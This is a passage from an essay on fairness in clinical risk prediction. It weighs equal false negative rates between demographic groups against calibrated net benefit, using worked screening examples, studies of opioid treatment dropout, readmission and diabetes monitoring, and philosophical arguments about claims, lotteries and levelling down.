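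Pfohl and colleagues then compared ordinary training with several fairness objectives. Some penalised differences between groups in AUC or average prediction error. Others were designed to improve results for the group with the worst results. A third set penalised gaps in false negative and false positive rates, and the researchers tested this penalty at five strengths. They also calculated calibrated net benefit, which adjusts the cut-off to compensate for distortion in the scores. Without this correction, a model that ranks patients well but has distorted scores would look less useful than it could be with a suitable cut-off.

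Pfohl and colleagues found that the fairness objectives typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen cut-off, whether or not the ordinary model had unequal error rates. This is a stronger finding than an average loss would be, because a supporter of equal error rates could accept an average loss if the worse-off group gained.

The finding assumes that records are equally accurate for every group and that there is no shortage of treatment. The calculation also applies the same proportional reduction in risk from statins, taken from trials, to all groups. About 82% of patients had records that ended without an event before ten years, because they changed insurer, died or started a statin. The researchers compensated by giving more weight to similar patients with complete records, but weighting can't correct for differences that the records don't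 contain.

Like the calculator study, this one concerns penalties applied during training. Pfohl and colleagues argue from theory that moving cut-offs away from the break-even risk also lowers net benefit, but they did not test this experimentally.

A gap in false negative rates can still be a useful sign that a score is faulty. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, a review of artificial intelligence in heart disease, describes models that missed a larger share of future cases in women than in men among 109,490 patients. The models also tended to underestimate women's risk, so correcting women's scores would probably both narrow the gap and improve their care.

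### Who is likely to leave opioid treatment

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested separate cut-offs directly when predicting which patients would drop out of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. They used 366,825 American treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019. A clinic could use such predictions to decide who gets reminders, counselling or help with transport. A false negative here is a patient who drops out without the clinic having offered extra support.

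All four of their models flagged Black patients more often than White patients. For the most accurate one, the published gaps and ratios imply roughly these rates:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share who left early | 60% | 53% |
| False negative rate | 21% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 57% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 68% |

As with COMPAS, the predictive values are equal but the error rates are far apart. Wang and colleagues interpret the higher false positive rate as the model overestimating Black patients' chance of leaving. The error rates alone can't establish this, because they would be much the same if more Black patients really were at high risk, as the model predicted. Only a comparison of predicted with actual risk in each group could settle the question.

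Wang and colleagues used a threshold optimiser, which searches for group-specific cut-offs, to close the gaps. For the same model, it reduced the gap in false positive rates from 26.8 to 1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the lower sensitivity to the higher rose from 71% to 99%. The optimiser did this by raising White patients' false positive rate and lowering Black patients'. In some of the experiments, both groups' false positive rates rose.

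In this setting, a flag leads to an offer of help. A higher cut-off lowers the false positive rate for Black patients, but it also leaves more of the Black patients who are about to drop out without an offer. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the value and cost of the support, which the study did not measure.

The method also failed with a neural network, where the gap in false positive rates fell only from 28.3 to 19.9 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network's scores were bunched near 0 and 1, so moving the cut-off changed few people's results.

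Removing race, ethnicity and age from the predictors barely changed accuracy, and the gaps remained, presumably because other predictors, such as employment and region, carried much of the same information. The models were not very accurate to begin with (AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69). The researchers repeated the analysis on episodes from 2020 to 2023 and found similar patterns.

The study measured error rates in old discharge records. Nobody received or missed any support because of the cut-offs, so the study can't show whether equalising the rates would keep more people in treatment.

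### Hospital admissions and a score that misses almost everyone

Hospitals also use scores to predict which patients will be admitted, or readmitted soon after going home. These scores can miss more cases among better-off patients. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared several readmission models in Maryland and Florida. In both states, the models were more likely to rate White patients as low risk when they were later readmitted, and Black and low-income patients as high risk when they were not. A hospital that equalised false negative rates there would have to shift follow-up care towards White and higher-income patients.

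The comparison also shows that which model is least biased depends on the measure and the state. In Maryland, a retrained version of a model from the federal Medicare agency had the smallest racial gap in false negative rates, while the HOSPITAL score had the smallest gap in false positive rates. In Florida, the LACE index had the smallest gap in false negative rates.

In *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the false negative rate as their main measure of fairness. Their score uses 13 personal and social facts, including age, housing, food insecurity and marital status, to predict hospital admission within a year. They adapted it to 17,857 adults in Florida, of whom 4.2% were admitted. They divided one group's false negative rate by the other's and treated any ratio outside 0.8 to 1.25 as unfair.

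Because so few patients were admitted, the team also tried training the model on a balanced sample, which it made by discarding most of the patients who stayed out of hospital. The two versions compare as follows:

| | Trained on all patients | Trained on a balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, under 65 | 99.9% | 48.2% |
| False negative rate, 65 and over | 99.6% | 23.2% |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 2.08 |
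| False negative rate, Hispanic patients | 98.9% | 53.6% |
| False negative rate, White patients | 99.8% | 38.8% |
| Ratio | 0.99 | 1.37 |

The model trained on all patients passes the fairness test because it misses almost everyone it should flag. Gou and colleagues call its false negative rates the most balanced and say it shows that predictive performance and fairness "can be achieved simultaneously". Yet it had only a 0.1% chance of flagging a younger patient who would go on to be hospitalised, compared with about 52% for the balanced-sample model, which fails the test. The balanced-sample model will also have flagged more people needlessly, so it isn't necessarily better, but nobody could choose between the models from the ratios alone.

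Whether the ratio indicates a violation also depends on whether it compares false negative rates or sensitivities. The version trained on all patients found 0.1% of cases among younger patients and 0.4% among older ones. The ratio of these sensitivities is 0.25, which would count as a serious violation under the same range, although the absolute difference is only 0.3 percentage points on either measure.

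Gou and colleagues chose a cut-off score of 0.69, at which the model identifies 32% of the patients who were admitted. The false negative rates in the table must have been calculated at a different cut-off, because they exceed 99% for both younger and older patients, and a model that misses that many in each group can't identify 32% overall. A hospital therefore can't use these rates to judge how fair the score would be at 0.69.

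The scores also can't be read as risks of admission. At a cut-off of 0.36, the model flagged 3,559 of the 5,355 patients in the test set, and only 5.6% of them were admitted. If the scores were calibrated, that share would be at least 36%. The team chose a cut-off of 0.69 as a compromise between several accuracy measures, without estimating how much an admission harms the patient or what help could prevent it.

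Gou and colleagues have built a prototype that would show doctors and social workers the score in the hospital's record system. Their study counted admissions to check the predictions, but it didn't test whether using the score prevents admissions.

### A ten-point rule in Oman

Omani researchers plan to use group-specific cut-offs only if the gap between groups is large enough. In 2024 Oman began giving continuous glucose monitors to children with type 1 diabetes. The sensors work best when children wear them nearly all the time, and many don't. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children* (Al Ghafri, Al Harthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned model to predict which children will wear the sensor on fewer than six days a week. A nurse would then offer their families three sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps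 people find their own reasons to change. The score would not affect whether a child gets a monitor.

The researchers consider false negatives the most serious error, because a missed child could go without support. They will compare false negative rates by sex, age band (10 to 13 and 14 to 18) and governorate. If two rates differ by more than 10 percentage points, the researchers will adjust the cut-offs by group and check the model again before anyone uses it.

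Ten points is a common choice. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* likewise treats a difference of more than 10 points in sensitivity as a sign of bias, in models that read chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19. But rules of this kind can disagree with rules based on ratios:

- False negative rates of 50% and 61% fail the ten-point rule but pass Gou and colleagues' test, because the ratio is 1.22.
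- Rates of 2% and 11% pass the ten-point rule but fail the ratio test, because one is more than five times the other.

The gap in the diabetes example, 1.7% versus less than 0.1%, would also pass under the Oman rule and fail under the Florida rule. Neither rule includes the harm of a missed case, and it is hard to see how to choose between them without considering that harm.

A more practical difficulty is the small number of children. About 1,500 had received monitors by February 2025, and the researchers expect roughly half to be irregular users. They plan to hold back a fifth of the data for testing. Even if data from all 1,500 children were usable, the test set would include only about 150 irregular users, or about 14 for each of the 11 governorates. Missing one more of them would raise a governorate's false negative rate by seven points. If the true rate were 20% everywhere, the highest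 and lowest governorate rates would typically differ by about 30 points by chance alone.

Comparisons by sex are safer, but with 75 irregular users of each sex and a true rate of 20% for both, a gap of more than 10 points would still appear about one time in eight. The problem gets much worse if the model requires answers to the psychological questionnaires, which the researchers plan to give to only 240 children. The test set would then contain about two irregular users per governorate. The rule as written includes no check for whether a gap could be due to chance.

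As further safeguards, the researchers will check calibration in each group and calculate net benefit over a range of cut-offs. Once the pilot starts, an independent committee will review the results for each group every six months. If it finds a meaningful gap, the researchers will stop using the score for that group and recalibrate the model. Recalibration is a better remedy than changing the cut-offs if the gap came from inaccurate scores.

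Al Ghafri and colleagues do intend to measure what happens to patients in a small pilot trial. In it, 25 newly diagnosed children will get the assessment and counselling, and another 25 will get usual care. The main outcome is how many days a week the children wear the sensor over 12 months, and the researchers will also record HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. They planned to start recruiting in the last quarter of 2026 and finish follow-up by the end of 2028.

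The trial will therefore test the score and the counselling together. To measure the effect of the group-specific cut-offs, both arms would need the same score and counselling, with different rules for the cut-off. Fifty children would be far too few for that comparison, because most of them would be treated the same under either rule.

### How often studies report fairness

Researchers who publish clinical prediction models seldom report fairness measures. As the introduction mentioned, Rountree and colleagues found none in 45 highly cited papers on heart disease and COVID-19. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites another review in which fewer than a quarter of 20 studies reported one, and most did not compare results between demographic groups. Both samples are small, and highly cited papers tend to be older, so practice may have improved since. Still, for many scores in use,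 nobody outside the developers' teams can say how large the gaps in false negative rates are.

Gupta, Sasaki and Crase, in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, describe how UC Davis Health in California audited a population health model it uses and found that the AUC varied between demographic groups. Such an audit can identify a group whose patients the model ranks poorly. Separate cut-offs can't fix this, because they don't change the order of patients within each group.

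Evidence about patients' health is scarcer than evidence about error rates, though hospitals can collect it. One American health system that serves many poor patients introduced prediction and automation tools to reduce readmissions, and tracked the results from October 2015 to January 2023. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025) reports that clinical and equity outcomes improved, and that the health system met the targets on which some of its funding depended. The evaluation covered the whole programme, so it provides little evidence about the effect of any single cut-off. A hospital that switched to group-specific cut-offs on a known date, and changed nothing else, could likewise compare readmissions or late diagnoses in each group before and after the switch.

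## Who gains and who loses under equal rates

Without such before-and-after records, whom equal false negative rates help and harm has to be calculated from patients' risks. The calculations below assume that the risks are accurate, that a test is worth the same to all patients with the same risk, and that the common cut-off is the break-even risk.

### The people affected

When a clinic uses the same cut-off for both groups, it usually misses a smaller share of the sick patients in the higher-risk group. It can equalise the false negative rates by raising that group's cut-off, lowering the other group's, or both.

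| People | What changes for them | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group, with a risk between the common and the raised cut-off | They lose the offer | A loss, because the test was worth having |
| Lower-risk group, with a risk between the lowered and the common cut-off | They get an offer | A loss, because the burden of the test exceeds its benefit |
| All other patients | Nothing | None |
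| Whoever pays for the tests | More tests, or fewer | A cost, or a saving |

No patient gains in expectation, even though the lowered cut-off reduces the false negative rate in the lower-risk group, where it was higher. The new offers go to a few sick people and many healthy ones, and nobody can tell them apart beforehand. The sick members of the higher-risk group were already getting the test, so the policy does nothing for them.

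The equal rate is also an average, so it need not match any patient's own chances. In the two-group clinic, setting both groups' rates at 11.1% gives people at 5% risk in group A a 44% chance of a test, by lottery, and people at the same risk in group B no chance. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, make a similar argument against the view that equal error rates give people fair chances. The principle behind that view requires equal chances for actual individuals, which equal group rates don't provide.

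### The size of each loss

Net benefit counts in cases found, so one can express each person's loss as a fraction of a case. Dividing the expected gain from an offer, rG − (1 − r)B, by the gain G shows that a patient who gets the wrong decision loses

|risk − break-even risk| / (1 − break-even risk)

With a break-even risk of 10%, an untested patient at 40% risk loses 0.30/0.90, or a third of a case. A tested patient at 5% risk loses 0.05/0.90, or about an eighteenth of a case. The total loss is 16.7 case-equivalents from leaving 50 people at 40% risk untested, and 12.3 from testing 222 people at 5% risk.

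These are expected values, and the actual outcomes look different. The table uses the same units as before, in which a needless test is a loss of 1 and finding a sick person is a gain of 9.

| | Those who turn out to be sick | Those who turn out to be healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people at 40% risk lose the test | 20 people lose 9 each | 30 people gain 1 each | −150 |
| 222 people at 5% risk get the test | 11 people gain 9 each | 211 people lose 1 each | −111 |

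Some people therefore turn out to benefit from parity. Because of the lower cut-off, 11 people in group A learn of an illness that the clinic would otherwise have missed. The 30 healthy people in group B avoid a needless test. A hospital that publicised only the 11 would give a misleading picture, as would a critic who said that the policy helps nobody.

Being flagged as high-risk does not in itself benefit a patient. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* contrasts a hospital that classifies tumours with a parole board that relies on predicted reoffending. A prisoner wants a low-risk label whether or not it is correct, but a patient wants the correct label, because a missed malignant tumour is fatal and needless treatment has very bad side effects. A group that is offered more tests is therefore not necessarily better off.

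### Three routes to the same rate

The table sets the two routes already described for the two-group clinic beside one that mixes them, again using lotteries.

| Route | False negative rate in both groups | Extra tests in A | Tests withdrawn in B | Sick people found | Loss in case-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off, for comparison | 20% and 11.1% | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Lower A only | 11.1% | 222 | 0 | 311 | 12.3 |
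| Change both | 16% | 100 | 28 | 294 | 14.7 |
| Raise B only | 20% | 0 | 50 | 280 | 16.7 |

Equalizing false negative rates with the smallest increase in expected loss puts the whole increase on group A, which had the higher false negative rate. Most people would have expected it to fall on group B.

With risks spread smoothly, it is usually cheaper to move both cut-offs, because small moves away from the break-even risk cost little. Groups C and D from the section on methods, with risks spread evenly up to 60% and 20%, show how much this matters:

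- Lowering only D's cut-off, from 10% to 3.3%, loses 12.3 case-equivalents.
- Raising only C's cut-off, from 10% to 30%, loses 37.0.
- Moving C to 15% and D to 5%, the solution that the harmonic-mean condition gives, loses 9.3.

Of those 9.3 case-equivalents, 6.9 fall on group D, which again had the higher false negative rate, and 2.3 on group C. Both groups end up worse off than under the common cut-off. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) show that, in general, making a parity rule stricter can have this effect. They conclude that always preferring the "more fair" classifier violates the Pareto principle, the rule in welfare economics that a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Returning to the common cut-off would be such a change for the two groups.

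Including what the health service spends on tests can change the ranking of the routes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention patients' own costs of screening, such as pay lost through time off work, but a break-even risk that covers only those costs leaves out what the insurer or taxpayer pays. Suppose each test in the two-group clinic also costs the health service half a unit, leaving aside the cost of treating the people it finds. If A's cut-off is lowered, patients lose 111 units and the service spends another 111. If B's is raised, patients lose 150 units but the service saves 25. The total loss is 222 units for lowering A's cut-off and 125 for raising B's. Raising B's has the smaller total whenever a test costs the service more than a seventh of a unit. A hospital under financial pressure that has promised equal rates therefore has a reason to reach them by withdrawing tests from people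 at 40% risk.

### A fixed number of tests

If the clinic can do exactly 1,000 tests, it can't choose between the routes, because every extra test in one group means one fewer in the other. The common cut-off uses all 1,000, with 500 in each group. If x tests move from people at 40% risk in group B to people at 5% risk in group A, the rates are equal when

(25 + 0.4x)/225 = (25 − 0.05x)/125

The solution is x = 40.8, so equalizing the false negative rates moves about 41 tests from group B to group A and sets both rates at 18.4%. The clinic misses about 16 more sick people in group B and finds about two more in group A, so it finds about 14 fewer with the same number of tests. The loss is 15.9 case-equivalents rather than 14 because about 14 more tests now go to people who are not sick.

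The 41 people in group A don't gain from this in expectation, because at 5% risk they are better off without the test. People in group A can gain when tests are so scarce that some who would benefit go without. With only 500 tests, the clinic finds the most cases by testing only the people at 40% risk in group B, so it misses every sick person in group A. Equalizing the false negative rates would move about 263 of those tests to people at 20% risk in group A. They would gain 29 case-equivalents in total, while the people in group B who lost their tests would lose 88. Both rates would be 58%, and the clinic would find 147 sick people instead of 200.

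When places are limited, some patients gain, even in expectation, and others lose as a result. Thomsen gives the example of a university with 100 places, where a fairer ranking can change who is turned away but can't reduce how many. Corbett-Davies and colleagues distinguish such cases from diabetes screening in the same way. They argue that when everybody could have the test, one can add up what it is worth to each person, but when places are limited, people may reasonably disagree about which distribution is best.

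There is a little evidence about what the public thinks of such trade-offs, though not in medicine. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagined a city with a $10,000 budget for rides to court, where Black residents cost more to transport because they live further from the courthouse. Maximising court appearances would add 730 and give Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides would add 710. The researchers gave 144 Americans a choice of this kind. The most common answer was the split that matched the population, and only 19% chose to maximise appearances.

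The respondents were giving up about 3% of the benefit, and parity in the 1,000-test clinic reduces the number of cases found by about 5%. But everybody who gets a ride in the court example is more likely to turn up. The survey suggests that many people would accept a small overall loss to share something useful more evenly, as in the clinic with 500 tests. It provides little evidence about whether they would accept giving tests to people who are better off without them.

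### Parity can burden the group with more disease

The group with more illness is often the one that loses worthwhile offers. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes this point about false positive rates and says the argument for false negative rates is analogous. Long writes that equal rates require a relatively higher cut-off for the group with the higher base rate. In a bail hearing, a higher cut-off might look like leniency towards that group. Long then imagines a scheme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Under equal false positive rates, Black defendants, who have more rearrests in Broward County, would have to reach a much higher risk than white defendants to get the money. Medical offers are more like the cash scheme than the bail hearing, at least for patients above the break-even risk.

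Long presents the link between base rates and error rates as universal, which is too strong, as the two-group clinic showed for false positives. For false negatives, the link does hold whenever group B's share of patients rises steadily with risk. If the score is calibrated, group B makes up the same share of sick patients at each risk level as it does of all patients at that level. Group B's sick patients therefore tend to have higher scores than group A's, so any common cut-off misses a smaller share of them.

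The direction can reverse when the score predicts poorly for the group with more disease. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, point out that a disease may present differently in women and men, making the same health indicators much more informative for one sex than for the other. Suppose the score separates sick from healthy people badly in group E and well in group F, and the cut-off is again 10%.

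| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 900 people at 5%, 45 of them sick | 900 people at 1%, 9 of them sick |
| Above the cut-off | 100 people at 15%, 15 of them sick | 100 people at 31%, 31 of them sick |
| Base rate | 6% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 75% | 22.5% |

Group E has more disease and a much higher false negative rate, so equal rates would now favour it by giving it the lower cut-off. A poor score produces a high false negative rate only if it leaves most of the group below the cut-off. If the group's average risk were above the cut-off, a score that barely distinguished between its members would flag nearly everyone and miss almost no cases.

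Even here, parity is a bad remedy. The clinic would have to test 630 more people at 5% risk to bring group E's rate down to 22.5%, at a loss of 35 case-equivalents. It could instead raise group F's rate to 75%, the same as group E's, by refusing the test to 68 people at 31% risk, at a loss of 15.8. A program that equalised the rates with the smallest loss would use the second option, which does nothing for group E.

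The other common reason for a reversal is that the score understates risk in the group with more disease, as a single BMI cut-off did for minority patients in the diabetes guidelines. Suppose people in that group with a score of 8% actually have a 16% risk. Lowering the cut-off to 8% gives them a test they all should have had, so they gain in expectation and nobody else has to lose. Among this section's cases without a shortage, this is the only one where changing the cut-off makes patients better off in expectation. Correcting the score would achieve the same gain, and the clinic would also know when to stop lowering the cut-off.

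### Levelling down

Refusing tests in group F to match the poor results in group E is levelling down, which means making people equal by making the better-off worse off while benefiting nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the idea against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, a disaster that blinded everyone who can see would be in one way good, because it would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind. Egalitarians can answer that the disaster would still be terrible overall, since they also care how well people's lives go, but Parfit's objection is that it would not be good in any way.

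Thomsen applies the objection to medical algorithms with an invented tool for distinguishing malignant from benign tumours. It is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve it for the minority. The only way to make accuracy equal is to misdiagnose more majority patients. Thomsen says this "cannot be a moral improvement in any respect", and that the same objection applies to narrower measures such as sensitivity.

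Some philosophers defend levelling down as an improvement in one respect, but Thomsen thinks their argument offers little help to supporters of equal error rates. Egalitarians care about how well whole lives go, and a false negative rate is a poor guide to that. A parity rule also treats making a privileged group worse off and making a disadvantaged group worse off as equally good ways to close a gap, but an egalitarian would object strongly to raising the diabetes cut-off for a group that has more diabetes and already gets less care.

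Readers can't tell from a published rate which route a hospital took. Weerts and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A gap in false negative rates may be useful evidence that a score serves group E badly, but a developer who has to remove the gap can do so without improving the service. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a lending model that looked fair on a ratio because it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile.

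### Finding more cases instead

Supporters of equal rates can reply that the clinic can equalize them without missing anyone it used to find. When it lowers group A's cut-off, for example, it finds more of the sick in the group it serves worse.

The reply is right about missed cases, but it fails if what matters is how well the clinic serves group A as a whole, because needless tests count too. Group A's net benefit falls from 55.6 to 43.2 while group B's stays at 166.7, so the policy equalises false negative rates by further reducing the benefit to the group that already gained less from screening. Whether this is levelling up or levelling down depends on whether one considers only the 11 people who turn out to be sick or all 222 who were offered a test.

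A better score can find more cases without this loss. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a comparison of methods for reducing bias, uses the condition that no group may do worse than it did under the original model. If a clinic measured "worse" by net benefit and already had the best cut-off for each group, this condition would rule out every change of cut-off, including the lower one for group A, and allow only improvements that use new information about the patients.

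New information doesn't guarantee equal rates, though. It can raise a group's false negative rate while improving its care, as the invented blood markers for group A did. Thomsen's account of harm suits this situation better than a parity rule. If developers could improve the tool for minority patients without making anyone worse off, then leaving it as it is harms those patients. If no improvement is possible, the errors are unfortunate, but the tool doesn't cause harm by making them. An auditor following this account would ask what else the hospital could have done, and would need more than the false negative rates to find out.

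Hardt and colleagues expected a parity requirement to push developers towards better data, but economic models suggest that it can do the opposite. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which firms facing a parity rule invest too little in learning, which can leave every group worse off, including the one the rule was meant to protect. In the paper's own model, doctors care about their patients but also earn money from using AI, and a rule requiring equal accuracy can harm disadvantaged patients even if the two groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the algorithm for them. These results are theoretical and concern equal accuracy and related rules. They show that requiring equal false negative rates could encourage or discourage investment in better algorithms, but not which effect is larger.

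### Small losses and a gap between groups

Each of the 222 people in group A tested at 5% risk loses only half a unit, or half the burden of one needless test. The clinic finds 11 sick people among them, for whom a great deal may be at stake. Someone might refuse to let 211 minor burdens outweigh 11 missed illnesses, even if the burdens add up to more than the benefits.

But this is a reason to test people at 5% risk, whichever group they belong to. Group B also has 500 people at that risk, 25 of them sick, and setting both false negative rates at 11.1% leaves all of them untested. Anyone who won't add up small burdens should want a lower common cut-off. In this clinic that would mean testing everybody, which happens to make both false negative rates zero. If risks were spread more smoothly, a lower common cut-off would find more cases but still leave a gap between the two rates. The same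 person should also reject raising group B's cut-off to make the rates equal, since that spares 30 people a needless test but misses 20 illnesses.

The remaining possibility is that the gap matters in itself, over and above the missed cases. The gap in the two-group clinic is 8.9 percentage points. Lowering A's cut-off to close it loses 12.3 case-equivalents, so it is worthwhile only if closing each point is worth more than 1.4 cases. But if each point is worth more than 1.9 cases, it would also be right to close the gap by leaving 50 people at 40% risk untested, if that were the only way. Accepting the first policy and rejecting the second on these grounds therefore requires a value in the narrow range between 1.4 and 1.9 cases per point. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues for a similar limit in general. On one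 way of measuring how bad inequality is, the levelling-down objection still forces egalitarians who also value well-being to give inequality very little weight.

A supporter could avoid the narrow range by giving extra weight to benefits for group A instead of to the gap. Weerts and colleagues note that different cut-offs imply that the same error is more serious in one group than in another, and that past injustice might justify this. Testing people at 5% risk makes sense only if a case in group A is worth at least 19 needless tests, more than twice the nine justified by the patients' own gains and burdens. Some people will find that acceptable if group A has received poor care in the past. In the diabetes example, the same reasoning would give the extra weight to White patients.

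## Arguments for and against equal false negative rates as fairness

If a clinic has accurate risks and enough tests, equalising its false negative rates makes no patient better off in expectation. People who still want equal rates usually appeal to fairness. Their best argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who are sick have a claim to be offered the test.
2. People with equal claims should have equal chances of getting what they have a claim to.
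3. A group's false negative rate is its sick members' chance of getting no offer.
4. So when the rates differ between groups, people with equal claims have unequal chances, which is unfair.

A critic of this argument has to find fault with one of its premises. Pointing to a loss of net benefit isn't enough, because a society can reasonably give up some benefit for fairness.

### Claims and lotteries

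The idea that fairness is about claims comes from the philosopher John Broome, whose theory Castro (2024) sets out in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* A person has a claim to a good when a reason to give it to them rests on a duty owed to them, and their need can create such a duty. Broome holds that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength", so people with equal claims should get equal amounts. A hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it equally could follow this rule only by giving the kidney to neither patient. Broome thinks the hospital should give it to one of them anyway, and draw lots to come as close to fairness as it can.

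*The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Holm, 2023) applies Broome's theory of fairness to prediction. Holm argues that rival fairness criteria share this theory but disagree about what gives someone a claim. Being sick gives someone a claim under equal false negative rates, whereas being flagged does so under equal positive predictive values. Holm thinks claims rest on people's actual outcomes, which favours equal error rates.

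Lotteries show that equal chances can matter. Long describes a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. Suppose the organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but they have only 120 places. A fair lottery gives every eligible man and woman a 20% chance of staying behind (Long mistakenly writes 25%). Similarly, if a hospital had 120 doses of a drug for 150 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, it would be plainly unfair to give patients of one race better odds of receiving it.

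Long suspects that equal error rates appeal to people largely because of cases like this. But the organisers know who can safely go, while a screening clinic doesn't know who is sick, so it can't hold a lottery among the sick and has to choose by risk. It can then even out sick people's chances of being selected only by applying different cut-offs to people at the same risk, which adds to the total harm from errors.

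### What the sick are owed

It is hard to deny that sick people have a claim to have their illness detected, but that claim may not support equal false negative rates. For Broome, fairness concerns only how people are treated relative to one another. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims "have been treated with perfect fairness" if all get the same amount, however small. If a clinic closed its screening programme, it would miss every sick person in both groups. Both false negative rates would be 100%, so by Broome's standard the clinic would have treated the sick with perfect fairness.

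Broome would still condemn the closure because claims ought to be satisfied, but in his theory that is a matter of goodness, not fairness. A sick person's claim to be found is therefore a reason to find more sick people in either group, but not by itself a reason to find the same share in both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar distinction between comparative and non-comparative complaints. A patient whose cancer was missed might say "You should have found it" or "You would have found it if I had belonged to the other group." The first complaint is just as strong if the other group has a higher false negative rate. Only the second bears on fairness in Broome's sense, and the false negative rates don't establish whether it is true.

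### Claims from illness and claims from risk

The fairness of equal false negative rates depends largely on whether a patient's claim to treatment comes from being ill or from being at risk. The argument for basing it on illness is that a woman with a tumour needs treatment just as much whether or not her doctor has evidence of it.

But if illness alone gives a person a claim to a test, the unfairness extends well beyond the gap between groups. In the two-group clinic, which tests everybody with a risk of at least 10%, group A has 25 sick people at 5% risk and 100 sick people at 20%. All 125 would have equal claims, yet the clinic tests only the 100 at higher risk. Matching group A's false negative rate to group B's doesn't remove this inequality. Because the clinic doesn't know who is sick, it could give every sick person the same chance of a test only by giving all patients the same chance.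 With 1,000 tests for its 2,000 patients, a lottery would find about 175 of the 350 sick people, while the common cut-off finds 300.

Nobody recommends such a lottery. A defender of equal rates can say that finding 125 more people justifies some unfairness, as using the kidney does. But then the defender has to explain why finding more cases justifies unequal chances between two sick members of group A but not between a sick member of group A and a sick member of group B. The defender might appeal to how society has treated the groups in the past, but that would be a different argument, because the premises above don't include history.

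If a patient's claim to the test depends on risk instead, a patient at 40% risk has a stronger claim than one at 20%. A patient below the break-even risk has no claim, because the test would probably do more harm than good. When tests are plentiful, the common cut-off therefore gives a test to everyone with a claim to one. Raising group B's cut-off to equalise the false negative rates at 20% would leave 50 people at 40% risk without a test, while everybody at 20% risk in group A would get one. The clinic would then be testing people with weaker claims than those it turned away.

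Castro and Loi are not convinced by Holm's view that claims must rest on outcomes. They refer readers to *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022), which weighs the moral arguments for calibration and for equal error rates. The view that claims come from illness is especially hard to apply to prognostic scores. A 50-year-old who will have a heart attack in eight years isn't sick today, and it may not yet be settled that the attack will happen. When doctors decide whether to prescribe statins, a patient's claim can rest on little except risk.

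Castro adds that claims differ in strength even among people who have the condition. A false negative rate counts a missed slow-growing tumour the same as a missed aggressive one. Two groups could therefore have equal rates even if all the aggressive tumours the clinic missed were in one group.

### A group's rate and a patient's chance

The weakest premise is that a group's false negative rate is its sick members' chance of being missed. Castro and Loi object that the rate is only an average. Most scores are deterministic, meaning that the same facts about a patient always lead to the same decision. Group A's false negative rate is 20%, but none of its sick members had a 20% chance of being missed. The chance was 100% for the 25 at 5% risk and zero for the 100 at 20% risk.

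Equal rates in large groups can also hide unequal rates in smaller ones. Suppose a score misses these numbers out of 100 sick people in each of four groups:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 30 | 10 | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| White patients | 10 | 30 | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| Both races | 40 of 200, or 20% | 40 of 200, or 20% | 80 of 400, or 20% |

The score has equal false negative rates by race and by sex, but a sick Black woman is three times as likely to be missed as a sick Black man. Castro and Loi make this point about Black women to show that the problem would remain even if scores involved some chance.

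A defender could reply that for a person who knows only that they are sick and belong to group A, the chance of being missed really is 20%. Castro and Loi leave room for a similar argument about "statistical individuals", such as the average sick man and the average sick woman, though they think it still needs much work.

This is a strange position to reason from, though, because the person would have to know whether they had the illness, which nobody knows at the time of screening, yet not know their own age and weight. Someone who knew only their group would want the cut-off that gave the group the greatest net benefit. That cut-off is the break-even risk, so members of both groups would choose the same one.

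Castro proposes a different way to apply Broome's theory. A lottery is fair if nobody who lost would have won by being friends with the hospital's staff, even if the result was in some sense inevitable. Similarly, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person been of another race, provided that race has no bearing on anyone's claim. Group-specific cut-offs do not meet this standard. Under the cut-offs that equalise false negative rates, an Asian patient with a 2.4% risk of diabetes is refused a test, but would get one at the same risk if the clinic classed the patient as White.

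A race-aware score can also fail the test, because changing a patient's race changes the estimated risk. Castro allows that race might sometimes be relevant to a claim, but doesn't settle when. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues have broader doubts about criteria of this type, and question whether anyone can say precisely what it means to change a person's race and keep everything else the same. They also report that, in many situations, one prominent definition permits only an algorithm that makes the same decision for everybody.

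### Long's two discussion sections

Long argues that differences in error rates don't matter in themselves. The main example concerns false positives. A teacher marks the papers of two discussion sections with the same rubric. Some papers deserve an A and the rest deserve a B. When the teacher gives a B, it is the right grade 80% of the time.

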